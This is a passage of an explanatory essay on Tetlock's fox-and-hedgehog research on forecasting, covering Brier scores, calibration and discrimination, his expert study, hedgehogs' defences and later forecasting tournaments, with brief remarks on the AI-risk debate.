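# Fox and Hedgehog Thinking in AI Risk Argument and Forecasting

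## What the fox and hedgehog labels mean and how forecasts are scored

"Fox" and "hedgehog" are names for two styles of thinking. A fox combines many partial models, adjusts case by case and distrusts grand theories. A hedgehog explains as much as possible with one central theory. The psychologist Philip Tetlock brought the labels into the study of prediction with *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which found that foxes did better than hedgehogs among experts forecasting world politics. This result bears on the dispute over whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, because much of that dispute consists of forecasts that nobody can check yet, so readers may judge the forecaster's way of thinking instead. Whether that is sensible depends on what the labels measure and what it means for one person to predict better than another.

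### From a line of Greek verse to a scale

The names come from a line by the ancient Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." The line survives in a collection of proverbs, and scholars disagree about what it meant. In *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953), an essay on Tolstoy's view of history, the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin granted that it may mean only that the fox, for all his cunning, cannot get past the hedgehog's one defence. But he used it figuratively to contrast hedgehogs, who relate everything to a single central vision, with foxes, who pursue many ends, often unrelated and sometimes contradictory. He counted Dante, Plato, Hegel and Dostoevsky as hedgehogs, and Shakespeare, Aristotle, Montaigne and Pushkin as foxes. These examples strongly suggest that he was not ranking the two types, and he was not writing about prediction.

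Berlin distrusted the contrast as soon as he had drawn it. Pressed too far, he wrote, it becomes "artificial, scholastic and ultimately absurd", though he thought it a fair starting point for looking and comparing. Most of the essay is about a man who doesn't sort cleanly. Berlin's hypothesis was that Tolstoy was by nature a fox but believed in being a hedgehog, and so misdescribed his own gifts. (Ask Tolstoy to fill in a questionnaire about his thinking, then, and he comes out a hedgehog. Read the novels and he comes out a fox.)

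Scholars have also had trouble classifying Berlin himself. Carlsmith, in *The Bed, the Map and the Butterfly*, an essay on Berlin's idea of political judgement, notes that Berlin's range of subjects makes him look like a fox and that he tended to present himself as one. But John Gray finds a single idea throughout Berlin's work, that genuine values are many and can conflict. Michael Ignatieff finds freedom and its betrayal, and Steven Marcus concludes that Berlin's one big thing was being a fox. Carlsmith suggests another central idea, Berlin's hostility to forcing a complicated world into a simple frame. It seems that anyone who looks hard enough for one central idea in a large body of writing will find one, which is a reason for care when calling a living writer a hedgehog based on a few essays.

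Berlin used the labels fox and hedgehog for two kinds of person, with awkward cases in between. Tetlock's version is a continuum, according to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of his book, so an expert can be more or less of a hedgehog. Tetlock also applied the labels to beliefs about cause and effect in politics, whereas Berlin had applied them to visions of life. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues including Tetlock, describes hedgehogs as preferring parsimony in political explanations and foxes as preferring an eclectic blend of causal rules. It adds that the concept draws on "need for closure", a psychologists' term for disliking ambiguity and wanting to reach a conclusion quickly, often before all the evidence is in.

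The labels also describe temperament. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock (2007) described hedgehogs as people who happily extend one grand theory into many domains and express their views with great confidence, and foxes as diffident in their forecasts and ready to adjust to events. A summary of the book on De Gruyter Brill's website is more judgmental, saying that the hedgehog imposes "formulaic solutions on ill-defined problems".

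So the modern label combines how many theories a person uses, how sure the person sounds, and how readily the person changes course. These traits can occur separately. Someone could explain nearly everything by one theory and still assign modest probabilities to its predictions. Mellers and colleagues partly recognise this. They measured the fox-hedgehog trait, need for closure and actively open-minded thinking (the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and weighing it fairly) separately and called them distinct but related, but then combined them in a single hypothesis about open-mindedness and accuracy.

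If confidence is part of what makes a person a hedgehog, a finding that hedgehogs are overconfident is less surprising, because it partly follows from the definition. The definition doesn't imply that they are less accurate, since a confident person who is usually right gets an excellent score.

### Style, content and ability

Mellers and colleagues define cognitive style as how people typically think, and distinguish it from what people think about and how well they can think.

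A person's beliefs don't determine whether they are a fox or a hedgehog. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's radio show, that a hedgehog could be a libertarian, a socialist, an environmental "doomster" who expects an apocalypse, or a "boomster". The same is true of beliefs about AI. One person may arrive at a high probability of catastrophe by following a single argument to its conclusion, and another may arrive at the same number by adding up several partial arguments, none of which convinces them alone. Only the first is reasoning like a hedgehog. A person who thinks the probability is tiny can also get there either way.

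Ability is also distinct from thinking style. For forecasting, Mellers and colleagues single out inductive reasoning, numeracy and cognitive control, which is the ability to override an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. They count political knowledge separately. Researchers who attribute better forecasts to style also need to measure these abilities and political knowledge. If foxes were also better informed or better with numbers, a simple comparison with hedgehogs would not show whether style explained their better forecasts.

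### The Brier score

A forecast in the form of a probability is almost never simply right or wrong. If someone says 70% and the event doesn't happen, that is no refutation, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. One needs many forecasts and a rule for adding them up. The usual rule comes from the U.S. Weather Bureau, where Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed this:

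B = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of occasions, fᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome j on occasion i, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. In words, take the gap between each stated probability and what happened, square it, add up over the possible outcomes, and average over the occasions. The best score is 0. The worst is 2, for a forecaster who is always certain of something that doesn't happen. Mellers and colleagues give the simplest case: a forecaster puts 75% on one of two outcomes, that outcome occurs, and the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. (Many writers count only one of the two outcomes on a yes-or-no question, which halves every figure and makes 1 the worst score. Numbers from different sources need a check on this before anyone compares them.)

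Brier's worry was that scoring systems corrupt forecasters. A forecaster who knows the rule may study the rule instead of the weather, and may announce something other than what he thinks. The squared gap removes the temptation, and the reason takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is p and announces q. The score the forecaster should expect is

2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

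The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule "strictly proper". Someone who believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive should expect a score that is worse by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. Brier wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to back them up "is fooling nobody but himself".

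### Ten events, three forecasters

Take ten events, seven of which happen. Three people forecast all ten.

The first forecaster says 90% every time. Each event that happens adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the total score, and each that doesn't adds 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The average is (7 × 0.02 + 3 × 1.62) / 10 = 0.50, and nearly all of that comes from the three misses. Someone who said 50% to everything would also score exactly 0.50. This forecaster correctly judged that the events were likelier than not, but overstating the probability cancelled the benefit to the score. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his political experts were 90% confident something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

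The second forecaster says 70% every time. Each event that happens scores 0.18 and each that doesn't scores 0.98, for an average of 0.42. No other constant forecast does better on these ten events, but this forecaster has no idea which seven will happen.

The third says 90% for the seven that happen and 10% for the three that don't. Each forecast scores 0.02, so the average is 0.02.

Two different skills are at work here. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the rate at which the events occur. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out a standard way, due to Allan Murphy, of splitting the Brier score so that each skill gets its own number:

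score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always forecasts the overall rate, here 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for all three people. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each probability a forecaster uses and how often events given that probability happen. Discrimination measures how much the frequency of events differs between the groups to which the forecaster gives different probabilities.

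| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 90% for the seven, 10% for the three | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone who needs to know which events to prepare for. The third is slightly too cautious, since everything they put at 90% happened and nothing they put at 10% did. That calibration error is very small compared with the gain from telling the events apart.

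Calibration is also easier for someone else to repair than discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, write that calibration can always be corrected statistically after the fact, but that no such correction improves discrimination (they use the meteorologists' terms, reliability and resolution). Anyone who notices that the events the first forecaster calls 90% likely happen 70% of the time can replace 90% with 70%, which lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.42. Correction can't lower it further. If a forecaster gives every event the same probability, no correction can use those forecasts to separate the events that will happen from those that won't.

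Ten events are far too few to judge a forecaster. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time in the long run will still miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time, if the events are independent. Scores on different sets of questions also aren't comparable. If nine of the ten events had happened, a person who said 90% to everything would have scored 0.18 with no more insight than our second forecaster.

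Splitting the Brier score into parts such as calibration and discrimination is harder when the questions cover a mixture of topics, as they do in most studies of political forecasting. The overall rate is meaningful for daily rain, but Merkle and Hartman observe that for a mixture of stock prices, disease counts and wars it depends on which answer each question happens to list first, and the calibration and discrimination figures change with it. They propose averaging over the possible ways of grouping the answers. The total Brier score doesn't change with the order of the answers.

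### Reference classes

Nobody knows beforehand that seven of the ten events will happen, so the second forecaster's 70% usually comes from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose frequencies are used to estimate the chance of a new one. Brier's weatherman did this with climate records. In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten, so the best constant forecast was 30%, which scored 0.42. A forecaster whose records suggested 20% would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored 0.19. A roughly right reference class brings a forecaster close to calibration, and the rest of the improvement comes from knowing when the present case differs from the past ones.

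The method carries over to politics and economics. Mellers and colleagues mention a question about whether the price of Brent crude oil would pass $115 a barrel by a certain date. A numerate forecaster asks how far the price has to move and how often it has moved that far in that length of time. The same group taught some of its forecasters to think in "comparison classes" and take the "outside" view, which means starting from how such cases usually go before considering the particulars of this one.

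But every event belongs to many classes, and choosing which one to count cases in takes knowledge or a theory. Another of their questions was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A forecaster who read that most members were in favour might have used the class of proposals with majority support and concluded that recognition was close. One who knew the institution would have thought of proposals that permanent members of the Security Council have an interest in delaying. A fox would be expected to try several classes and settle on an estimate somewhere among the results, while a hedgehog would be expected to use the one class that fits their theory.

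Much of the disagreement about AI is over which reference class to use. Pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, while skeptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun think that is unlikely or far off. Few of their main claims can get a Brier score yet, because the events lie in the future, often have no date, and would happen at most once. The worst of them might also leave nobody alive to score the forecasts.

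## What Tetlock's study of expert forecasts found

Researchers can score most forecasts about world politics within a few years. Tetlock collected such forecasts from experts between the mid-1980s and 2003, and *Expert Political Judgment* reports the results.

### The experts and their questions

Tetlock followed 284 experts for about twenty years. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe them as anonymous volunteers whose work involved some forecasting, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins, they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience in their field.

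Each question offered three possible outcomes. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to sum to 10. For example, an expert might forecast whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain ground at the next election, or whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Most forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead. Experts also answered questions outside their own field, where Tetlock called them "dilettantes", so he could compare specialists with equally educated outsiders.

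Accounts of the book disagree about how many forecasts this produced. In WNYC Studios' radio programme *The Guessing Game*, the presenter Brooke Gladstone said that Tetlock had analysed more than 82,000 predictions, while The Scholar's Stage's blog post *Foxes, Hedgehogs, and Forecasting* gives a figure of about 28,000. Neither source explains what its figure counts. But every question took three ratings, and the larger figure is close to three times the smaller, so the larger probably counts single probabilities and the smaller counts answered questions. That would be roughly a hundred questions per expert.

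Tetlock's minimum standard was an imaginary "chimp" that gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the chimp always gets (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67. An expert who always puts 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, and must be right about 57% of the time to beat the chimp. An equally confident expert who is right half the time averages 0.76, so scoring worse than the chimp is at least as much a sign of overconfidence as of ignorance.

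The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2007), objected that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, because Tetlock deliberately avoided what he called "dumb questions". The fixed answers also prevented absurd guesses by the chimp. As Collins points out, nobody could predict that GDP would grow by a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters did far worse than the experts, a result that Collins thinks commentators on the book rarely mention.

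Tetlock, with Karvetski and colleagues, similarly complained in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers eager to expose false expertise had often exaggerated how badly the experts did. They wrote that the book never showed that the experts did no better than dart-throwing chimps. That is correct, though the experts did only slightly better.

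### The questionnaire behind the scale

Tetlock placed each expert between fox and hedgehog by means of a questionnaire. Overcoming Bias' *Quiz*, a blog post, reproduces thirteen statements from the book's appendix with a weight for each. The weights come from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together and how strongly each one reflects the common pattern. The blogger rescaled them to whole numbers. Agreeing with a statement adds its points, disagreeing subtracts them, and a positive total makes the person a fox. Some of the statements, in paraphrase:

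| Statement | Points for agreeing |
|---|---|
| Having read Berlin's description of the two types, I place myself towards the fox end | +7 |
| I dislike questions that have many possible answers | −6 |
| We are closer than many think to simple explanations of politics | −5 |
| Even after making up my mind, I am eager to consider other opinions | +5 |
| Politics is more like a cloud than a clock | +4 |
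| I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently | −4 |
| People who can't make up their minds annoy me | −3 |
| When solving a problem I often see so many options that it confuses me | +1 |

The full list is worth 54 points. Four of the statements, worth 19 points, concern what Berlin had in mind: whether the person identifies as a fox, how complex the world is, how predictable politics is, and whether simple explanations of it are within reach. The other nine, worth 35 points, concern general habits, such as making decisions quickly or enjoying the company of people who disagree. Someone could expect a single theory to explain nearly all of politics, lose all 19 points for it, and still be classed as a fox with a score of 16 by being patient, curious and slow to decide. So the hedgehogs Tetlock found to be worse forecasters were largely people who dislike ambiguity and make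 up their minds fast. Many of them presumably also had a big theory, but that counts for less on the scale than the name "hedgehog" suggests.

The questionnaire was one of many things Tetlock compared with accuracy. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a second Overcoming Bias post on the book, education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information made no significant difference, and political beliefs made little. Style of reasoning had the strongest correlation with accuracy, significant at the 1% level, which means that a correlation so strong would turn up by chance less than one time in a hundred if the two were unrelated. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, Tetlock concluded that "[w]hat experts think matters far less than how they think." Because he tested many factors, a fluke is more likely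 than the 1% figure implies, and the remedy is to test the strongest correlation on new forecasters, as later tournaments did.

### How foxes and hedgehogs ranked

The blogger on Overcoming Bias took the scores below from the book. They are a composite measure of accuracy, not Brier scores. Higher is better, and the average expert scores zero.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
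| Cautious case-specific extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Aggressive case-specific extrapolation | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0.00 |
| Contemporary base rate | 0.00 |
| Chimps | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Restrictive base rate, recent past | −0.025 |
| Expansive base rate, recent past | −0.045 |

The three base-rate methods use the frequency of each outcome as its probability. Two of them take the frequencies from the recent past. The contemporary one takes them from the whole period, including the years the experts were trying to predict, so no real forecaster could have used it. Case-specific extrapolation assumes that each country will go on as it has been going. Autoregressive distributed lag models, a standard tool in econometrics, predict a quantity from its own earlier values and those of related quantities.

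The order in the table is more reliable than the exact decimals, which come from a single blogger. Steve LeCompte, who runs an investment research website, also supports much of the order in his chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. He reports that the average expert barely beat the chimp, beat or tied some of the simpler algorithms, and lost badly to the formal statistical models, as did even the most foxlike experts. Only the blogger places the hedgehogs below the chimp. This is plausible because the average expert beat the chimp by so little that any group much worse than average would fall below it, but it has less support than the finding that foxes beat hedgehogs.

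The blogger also reports that the best foxes' forecasts accounted for 20% of the variation in outcomes, the worst hedgehogs' for less than 7%, and the autoregressive models' for 47% on average. Comparing the best foxes with the worst hedgehogs makes the typical difference between the two groups look larger than it was.

In the table, the foxes are 0.04 ahead of the hedgehogs, and the best models are 0.055 ahead of the foxes. Anyone with enough data to fit a model would have gained more from doing so than from replacing a hedgehog with a fox. Such a model also applies the same method to every country, which is not how foxes work.

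Much of the foxes' lead seems to come from expecting less change. LeCompte reports that experts in general overestimated the probability of change, and that hedgehogs did so more than foxes. This is what one would expect of people with a strong theory, because theories of politics are usually about what will drive events in some direction. The foxes' lead may therefore be smaller in a period of upheaval, when leaning towards the status quo works less well. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If so, expecting little change helps with a three-year forecast but could hurt with one that covers decades.

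### Where the gap widened

Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs, surprisingly, forecast worse inside theirs, according to a post on Overcoming Bias. These opposite effects may partly explain why specialists as a whole did no better than dilettantes. LeCompte interprets the hedgehog result to mean that the more hedgehogs know, the less flexible their thinking becomes. A hedgehog who knows a country's history has more cases that fit the theory and more ways to explain away the ones that don't.

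The effect of political extremism also differed between foxes and hedgehogs. Moderate and extremist foxes were about equally accurate (LeCompte reports that extremism even helped foxes slightly), but extremist hedgehogs did much worse than moderate ones. The worst forecasters had both a strong ideology and a liking for one big idea.

Foxes forecast more accurately than hedgehogs on both short-range and long-range questions, but the gap was wider on long-range ones. Hedgehogs' long-range forecasts were weakest in their own field. The Long Now Foundation's summary of Tetlock's 2007 talk also reports that hedgehogs fell furthest behind on long-term forecasts.

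"Long-range" here mostly means about five years. Tetlock also gathered a few forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change. He scored them with Karvetski and colleagues after the last ones came due in 2022. The samples were small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997). Specialists on the spread of nuclear weapons clearly beat the other forecasters, averaging 0.034 against 0.057 on the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score. Specialists on borders did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). So expertise sometimes helps over long periods, depending on the subject. But Tetlock and colleagues lacked the resources to measure thinking style, so the results can't show whether foxes keep their lead over 25 years.

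More famous experts were slightly less accurate. The blogger on Overcoming Bias calls the correlation mild, and it was the strongest in a group of background factors that had no significant effect, so it gives little reason to distrust a particular well-known expert. LeCompte adds that experts who were more prominent in the media were also more overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that producers select for overconfidence. If one guest confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia, and another lists the sources of instability and the forces holding the country together and expects no major change, the producer invites the first. But a correlation can't rule out that fame also changes experts, and that those who are always supplying bold opinions come to believe them.

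Only one dimension of political belief was related to accuracy, and only weakly. Tetlock called it doomster-boomster, and it measures optimism about human potential. Whether experts leaned left or right, or were realists or idealists about international relations, made no significant difference. On all these scales, moderates tended to do somewhat better than people at the ends. LeCompte reports that extreme optimists overestimated how likely things were to improve, that extreme pessimists overestimated how likely things were to get worse, and that both groups pulled down the hedgehogs' average. The study is therefore evidence against the most confident boomsters as well as against doomsters.

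### Changing one's mind too little and too much

Tetlock also wanted to know whether experts learned from their mistakes. Bayes' theorem provides a standard for how much people should change their confidence in a view after an event, given how sure they were beforehand and how likely the event was under that view and its rivals. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to about 57%.

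When events went against them, foxes shifted their beliefs 59% of the distance that the theorem requires and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, the fox would end up 67% sure of the theory and the hedgehog 76%. When events went their way, LeCompte reports, foxes moved 60% of the required distance and hedgehogs 80%. Foxes updated too little by about the same proportion in both directions. Hedgehogs took nearly full credit for their successes and largely ignored their failures, so a hedgehog who is right half the time can grow more confident every year. Collins adds that in some of the exercises, hedgehogs became surer of a view after the evidence had gone against it. Hedgehogs also remembered their past forecasts as more accurate than they were, and did so more than foxes.

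Tetlock found that imagining alternatives, which one would expect to help hedgehogs, led experts to give probabilities that added up to more than 1, and that foxes made this error most. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them consider branching scenarios with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of ill feeling. Their probabilities summed to 1 for the simple question, as they should, but to 1.58 on average for the branching version, and to 2.09 among foxes. Each scenario sounded possible once it was spelled out, and foxes were the most willing to take each one seriously.

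The usual fix is to scale the probabilities down until they sum to 1, but this doesn't restore the original forecast. In an invented example, a fox begins with an 80% chance that Canada will stay together and a 20% chance that it will break up. After the exercise, the probabilities of the scenarios in which it stays together sum to 1.19, and those of the scenarios in which it breaks up sum to 0.90. Dividing both by 2.09 leaves a 43% chance of a break-up, more than double the starting figure, though the fox has learned nothing new about Canada. LeCompte reports that the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and that when experts had to correct their sums, hedgehogs tended to return to their first forecasts while foxes moved towards the scenarios. The foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. The hedgehogs had dismissed the scenarios that didn't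 suit their theories, and their scores didn't change.

LeCompte says the evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy is limited, but it fits an older finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Gardner and Tetlock describe in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). People often give a higher probability to a dam collapse in California that causes mass drowning than to mass drowning in California from any cause, even though the first is one case of the second. Added details make a story feel likelier when they can only make it less likely. The open-mindedness that helps foxes notice evidence against a favourite theory therefore also makes them more easily persuaded by a detailed story.

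### The hedgehogs' defences

Hedgehogs who learned of their scores offered many defences, and Tetlock devoted a chapter to testing whether any of them closed the gap with the foxes. He rewrote the scoring rule as each defence seemed to require, then compared the groups again.

The hedgehogs first argued that they had faced harder questions. A stable democracy is easier to forecast than a country in turmoil, and a fair score should allow for that. When Tetlock adjusted for difficulty, both groups' scores improved, but the hedgehogs still trailed the foxes.

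Others said that they had made the right mistake. In his opening chapter, Tetlock cites some supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who conceded that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but argued that this was more prudent than underestimating it. Someone who thinks a missed threat is much worse than a false alarm may reasonably want a forecaster to err on the side of alarm. But a forecaster who adjusts probabilities for this reason mixes up how likely something is with how bad it would be, and the audience can no longer separate the two. Tetlock tried scoring rules that allowed for such values, and Collins reports that none of them closed the gap.

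Credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs more. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 1.62. If the scorer accepts that the event almost happened and counts it as half an occurrence, the score falls to 0.32. Hedgehogs gain more than foxes because they have more misses to excuse. But according to LeCompte, the adjustment has to be implausibly large to remove the whole gap. Many experts argued that their own forecasts had nearly come true, and almost none suggested that their rivals deserved the same credit.

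The result of this kind of adjustment depends heavily on which near misses the scorer accepts. In the 25-year study, the specialists' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had happened.

Hedgehogs also claimed credit for bold forecasts. They used probabilities of 0% and 100% more often than foxes, and when something surprising happens, there is usually a hedgehog who predicted it. Tetlock gave extra credit for extreme forecasts that came true, but found that no reasonable amount made up for the extreme forecasts that failed. In their 2011 reply to critics on Cato Unbound, he and Gardner still called the appeal to bold forecasts a more plausible defence than some others. Hedgehogs' occasional spectacular hits come with a high rate of false alarms, and whether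 the hits are worth it is a value judgement. If a precaution against a terrible event takes little money or effort, a listener might well accept many false alarms, but then shouldn't treat the hedgehog's stated probability as an estimate of the risk.

Hedgehogs disputed whether events had refuted their forecasts, but foxes did so about as often, so allowing for these disputes made no difference. Some hedgehogs said that the study was too short, and that irreversible trends would prove them right in the end. But the hedgehogs held many incompatible ideologies, so at most a few of them could be right about where the world was heading. Any particular hedgehog's long-term theory could still be true, but the hedgehog's confidence is poor evidence for it, since hedgehogs with opposite theories were just as confident.

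When Tetlock averaged the hedgehogs' forecasts, the result was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The averaged hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the averaged fox forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes. Averaging helped the hedgehogs because their opinions varied, so the extreme errors of different camps partly cancelled out. Collins suggests that a team of hedgehogs might curb one another's excesses.

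Two objections concern what Tetlock asked and whom he asked, so no new scoring rule could answer them. The economist John Cochrane argued that nobody can do well at plain forecasts of the kind Tetlock collected, and that hedgehogs excel at conditional ones. Economist Robin Hanson's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) gives the example of how GDP would change given a big stimulus. An economist with a good theory may be able to predict what the stimulus would do without being able to predict whether the legislature will pass it.

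Gardner and Tetlock replied that this deserved a test but would be very hard to test. If a government enacts a similar policy and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always say that it wasn't quite the right policy, as experts in the study did. They also doubted the claim because experts were no better or worse at predicting policy changes, which are usually the "if" part of such a forecast, than at predicting economic or military outcomes, and tended to become less accurate as the combination of events grew more complex. But Cochrane claims that the theory is right about the link between policy and result, and evidence about predicting each separately doesn't settle that.

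In *Judging Judgment* (2010), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita objected to Tetlock's choice of experts. He argued that Tetlock had picked people for how many facts they knew about a country or subject, and that their training did not teach them to turn facts into predictions. Someone who has studied negotiation and credible commitment in general, he argued, might predict Chinese policy better than a career China specialist. Because relatively few scholars of international politics work with general quantitative laws, he thought the study had barely tested that approach. He pointed to his own record with game theory, which models how people with conflicting aims respond to one another, and to hundreds of predictions that he and others had published in peer-reviewed outlets, generally before anyone knew the outcomes.

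Bueno de Mesquita's objection is reasonable, and the strong showing of the autoregressive models gives it some support. An expert with a big idea and an impatient temperament forecasts very differently from a formal model that takes in data and produces a number, and only the first did badly in the study. Gardner and Tetlock allowed that he might be right that the best approach combines theory with detailed local knowledge, which his own method already does by taking its inputs from specialists on each country. They wanted a neutral referee to test his method, under scoring rules fixed in advance, against the plain average of the same specialists' forecasts. That average is often more accurate than 80% or more of the individuals who contribute to it.

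## Later tests of thinking style and accuracy

Mellers and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested his finding about thinking style on new forecasters between 2011 and 2013.

### A tournament with 743 forecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, set up a forecasting contest between five university teams. Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. The volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and before each season they took tests of reasoning, political knowledge and thinking style.

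Over two seasons of about nine months each, the volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions chosen by IARPA, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first months of 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt within eight weeks. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. Mellers and colleagues analysed the 743 people who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 forecasts. They left out the most accurate 2% of forecasters from the first season, whom they had moved into elite teams as the first "superforecasters". Including them didn't change the results.

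The 743 forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.30, better than the 0.53 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. People chose which questions to answer, and some questions were easier than others, so the researchers standardised each person's score on a question against everyone else's scores on the same question. In the table below, a negative correlation with this standardised score means that people with more of the trait tended to forecast more accurately.

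| Measure | Correlation with standardised Brier score |
|---|---|
| How often the person revised a forecast | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Ravens test (spotting patterns in shapes) | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge, second-year test | −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Self-rated hedgehog style | 0.09 |
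| Need for closure | 0.03 |

Mellers and colleagues reported that open-mindedness was the only one of the three style measures significantly related to accuracy. But the correlation for hedgehog style is almost the same size, with the opposite sign because open-mindedness helps accuracy and hedgehog style hurts it. With 743 people, the standard test gives the hedgehog correlation of 0.09 about a 1.4% chance of arising by luck, compared with about 1.2% for open-mindedness. Both are significant by the usual 5% standard, so this tournament doesn't show that open-mindedness matters and being a fox does not.

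Both effects are small. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, a correlation of 0.09 means that when two forecasters are drawn at random, the more foxlike one turns out more accurate about 53% of the time. For the Ravens test it is about 57%, and for frequency of revision about 66%. (That last figure flatters the habit of revising, because someone who revises late has seen more news. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, the effect of revising disappeared and the other effects remained.)

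Mellers and colleagues describe their hedgehog measure as one question, which summarises Berlin's distinction and asks whether the person is more of a hedgehog or more of a fox when making predictions. The answers run from 1, "very much more fox-like", to 5. Yet the paper's summary statistics list scores from 1.9 to 6, neither of which is a possible answer on that scale. The scores look like averages over several questions, perhaps on the seven-point scale that the team used for open-mindedness and need for closure. The choice of scale affects how to read the average of 3.82. On a five-point scale, it means that the forecasters saw themselves as slightly hedgehog-like, which is how Mellers and colleagues interpret it. On a seven-point scale, it would put them just on the fox side of the middle.

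The style measures also had little to do with one another. Self-rated hedgehogs had somewhat more need for closure (a correlation of 0.24), but being a fox and being actively open-minded correlated at only 0.09. In a seminar for the science salon Edge, Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described active open-mindedness as "close to this notion of being more foxlike". The two may be close as ideas, but in this sample a person's score on one was nearly useless for guessing the score on the other. Self-described foxes didn't revise their forecasts more often than self-described hedgehogs either, though Tetlock's original foxes had been much readier to change their minds after a surprise. (Counting revisions misses how far a person moves each time, so the two findings can both be true.)

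When Mellers and colleagues predicted accuracy from open-mindedness together with intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, open-mindedness no longer added anything significant. In a more elaborate model that also included revising and time spent, open-mindedness had a small effect of its own, the weakest in the model. The researchers concluded that it predicted accuracy less consistently than their other variables.

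### Why the link was weaker

Thinking style was the strongest correlate of accuracy in the original study, but here it is near the bottom of the list. Nobody can say exactly how much the effect shrank, because Tetlock's original accuracy scores and these correlations are in different units. Some of the drop is probably regression to the mean, which is expected when a result picked out from many is tested again. Several differences between the two studies may explain the rest.

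The tournament's measure of thinking style was cruder than Tetlock's. He had placed his experts by weighting their answers to thirteen statements, while the tournament, by its own account, relied on a single self-description. A noisy measure weakens any correlation, but noise alone can't explain much here. The open-mindedness scale had a reliability of 0.65, where 1 means that its items agree perfectly. Correcting for this, and for noise in the accuracy scores, raises the scale's correlation with accuracy from 0.10 to about 0.13.

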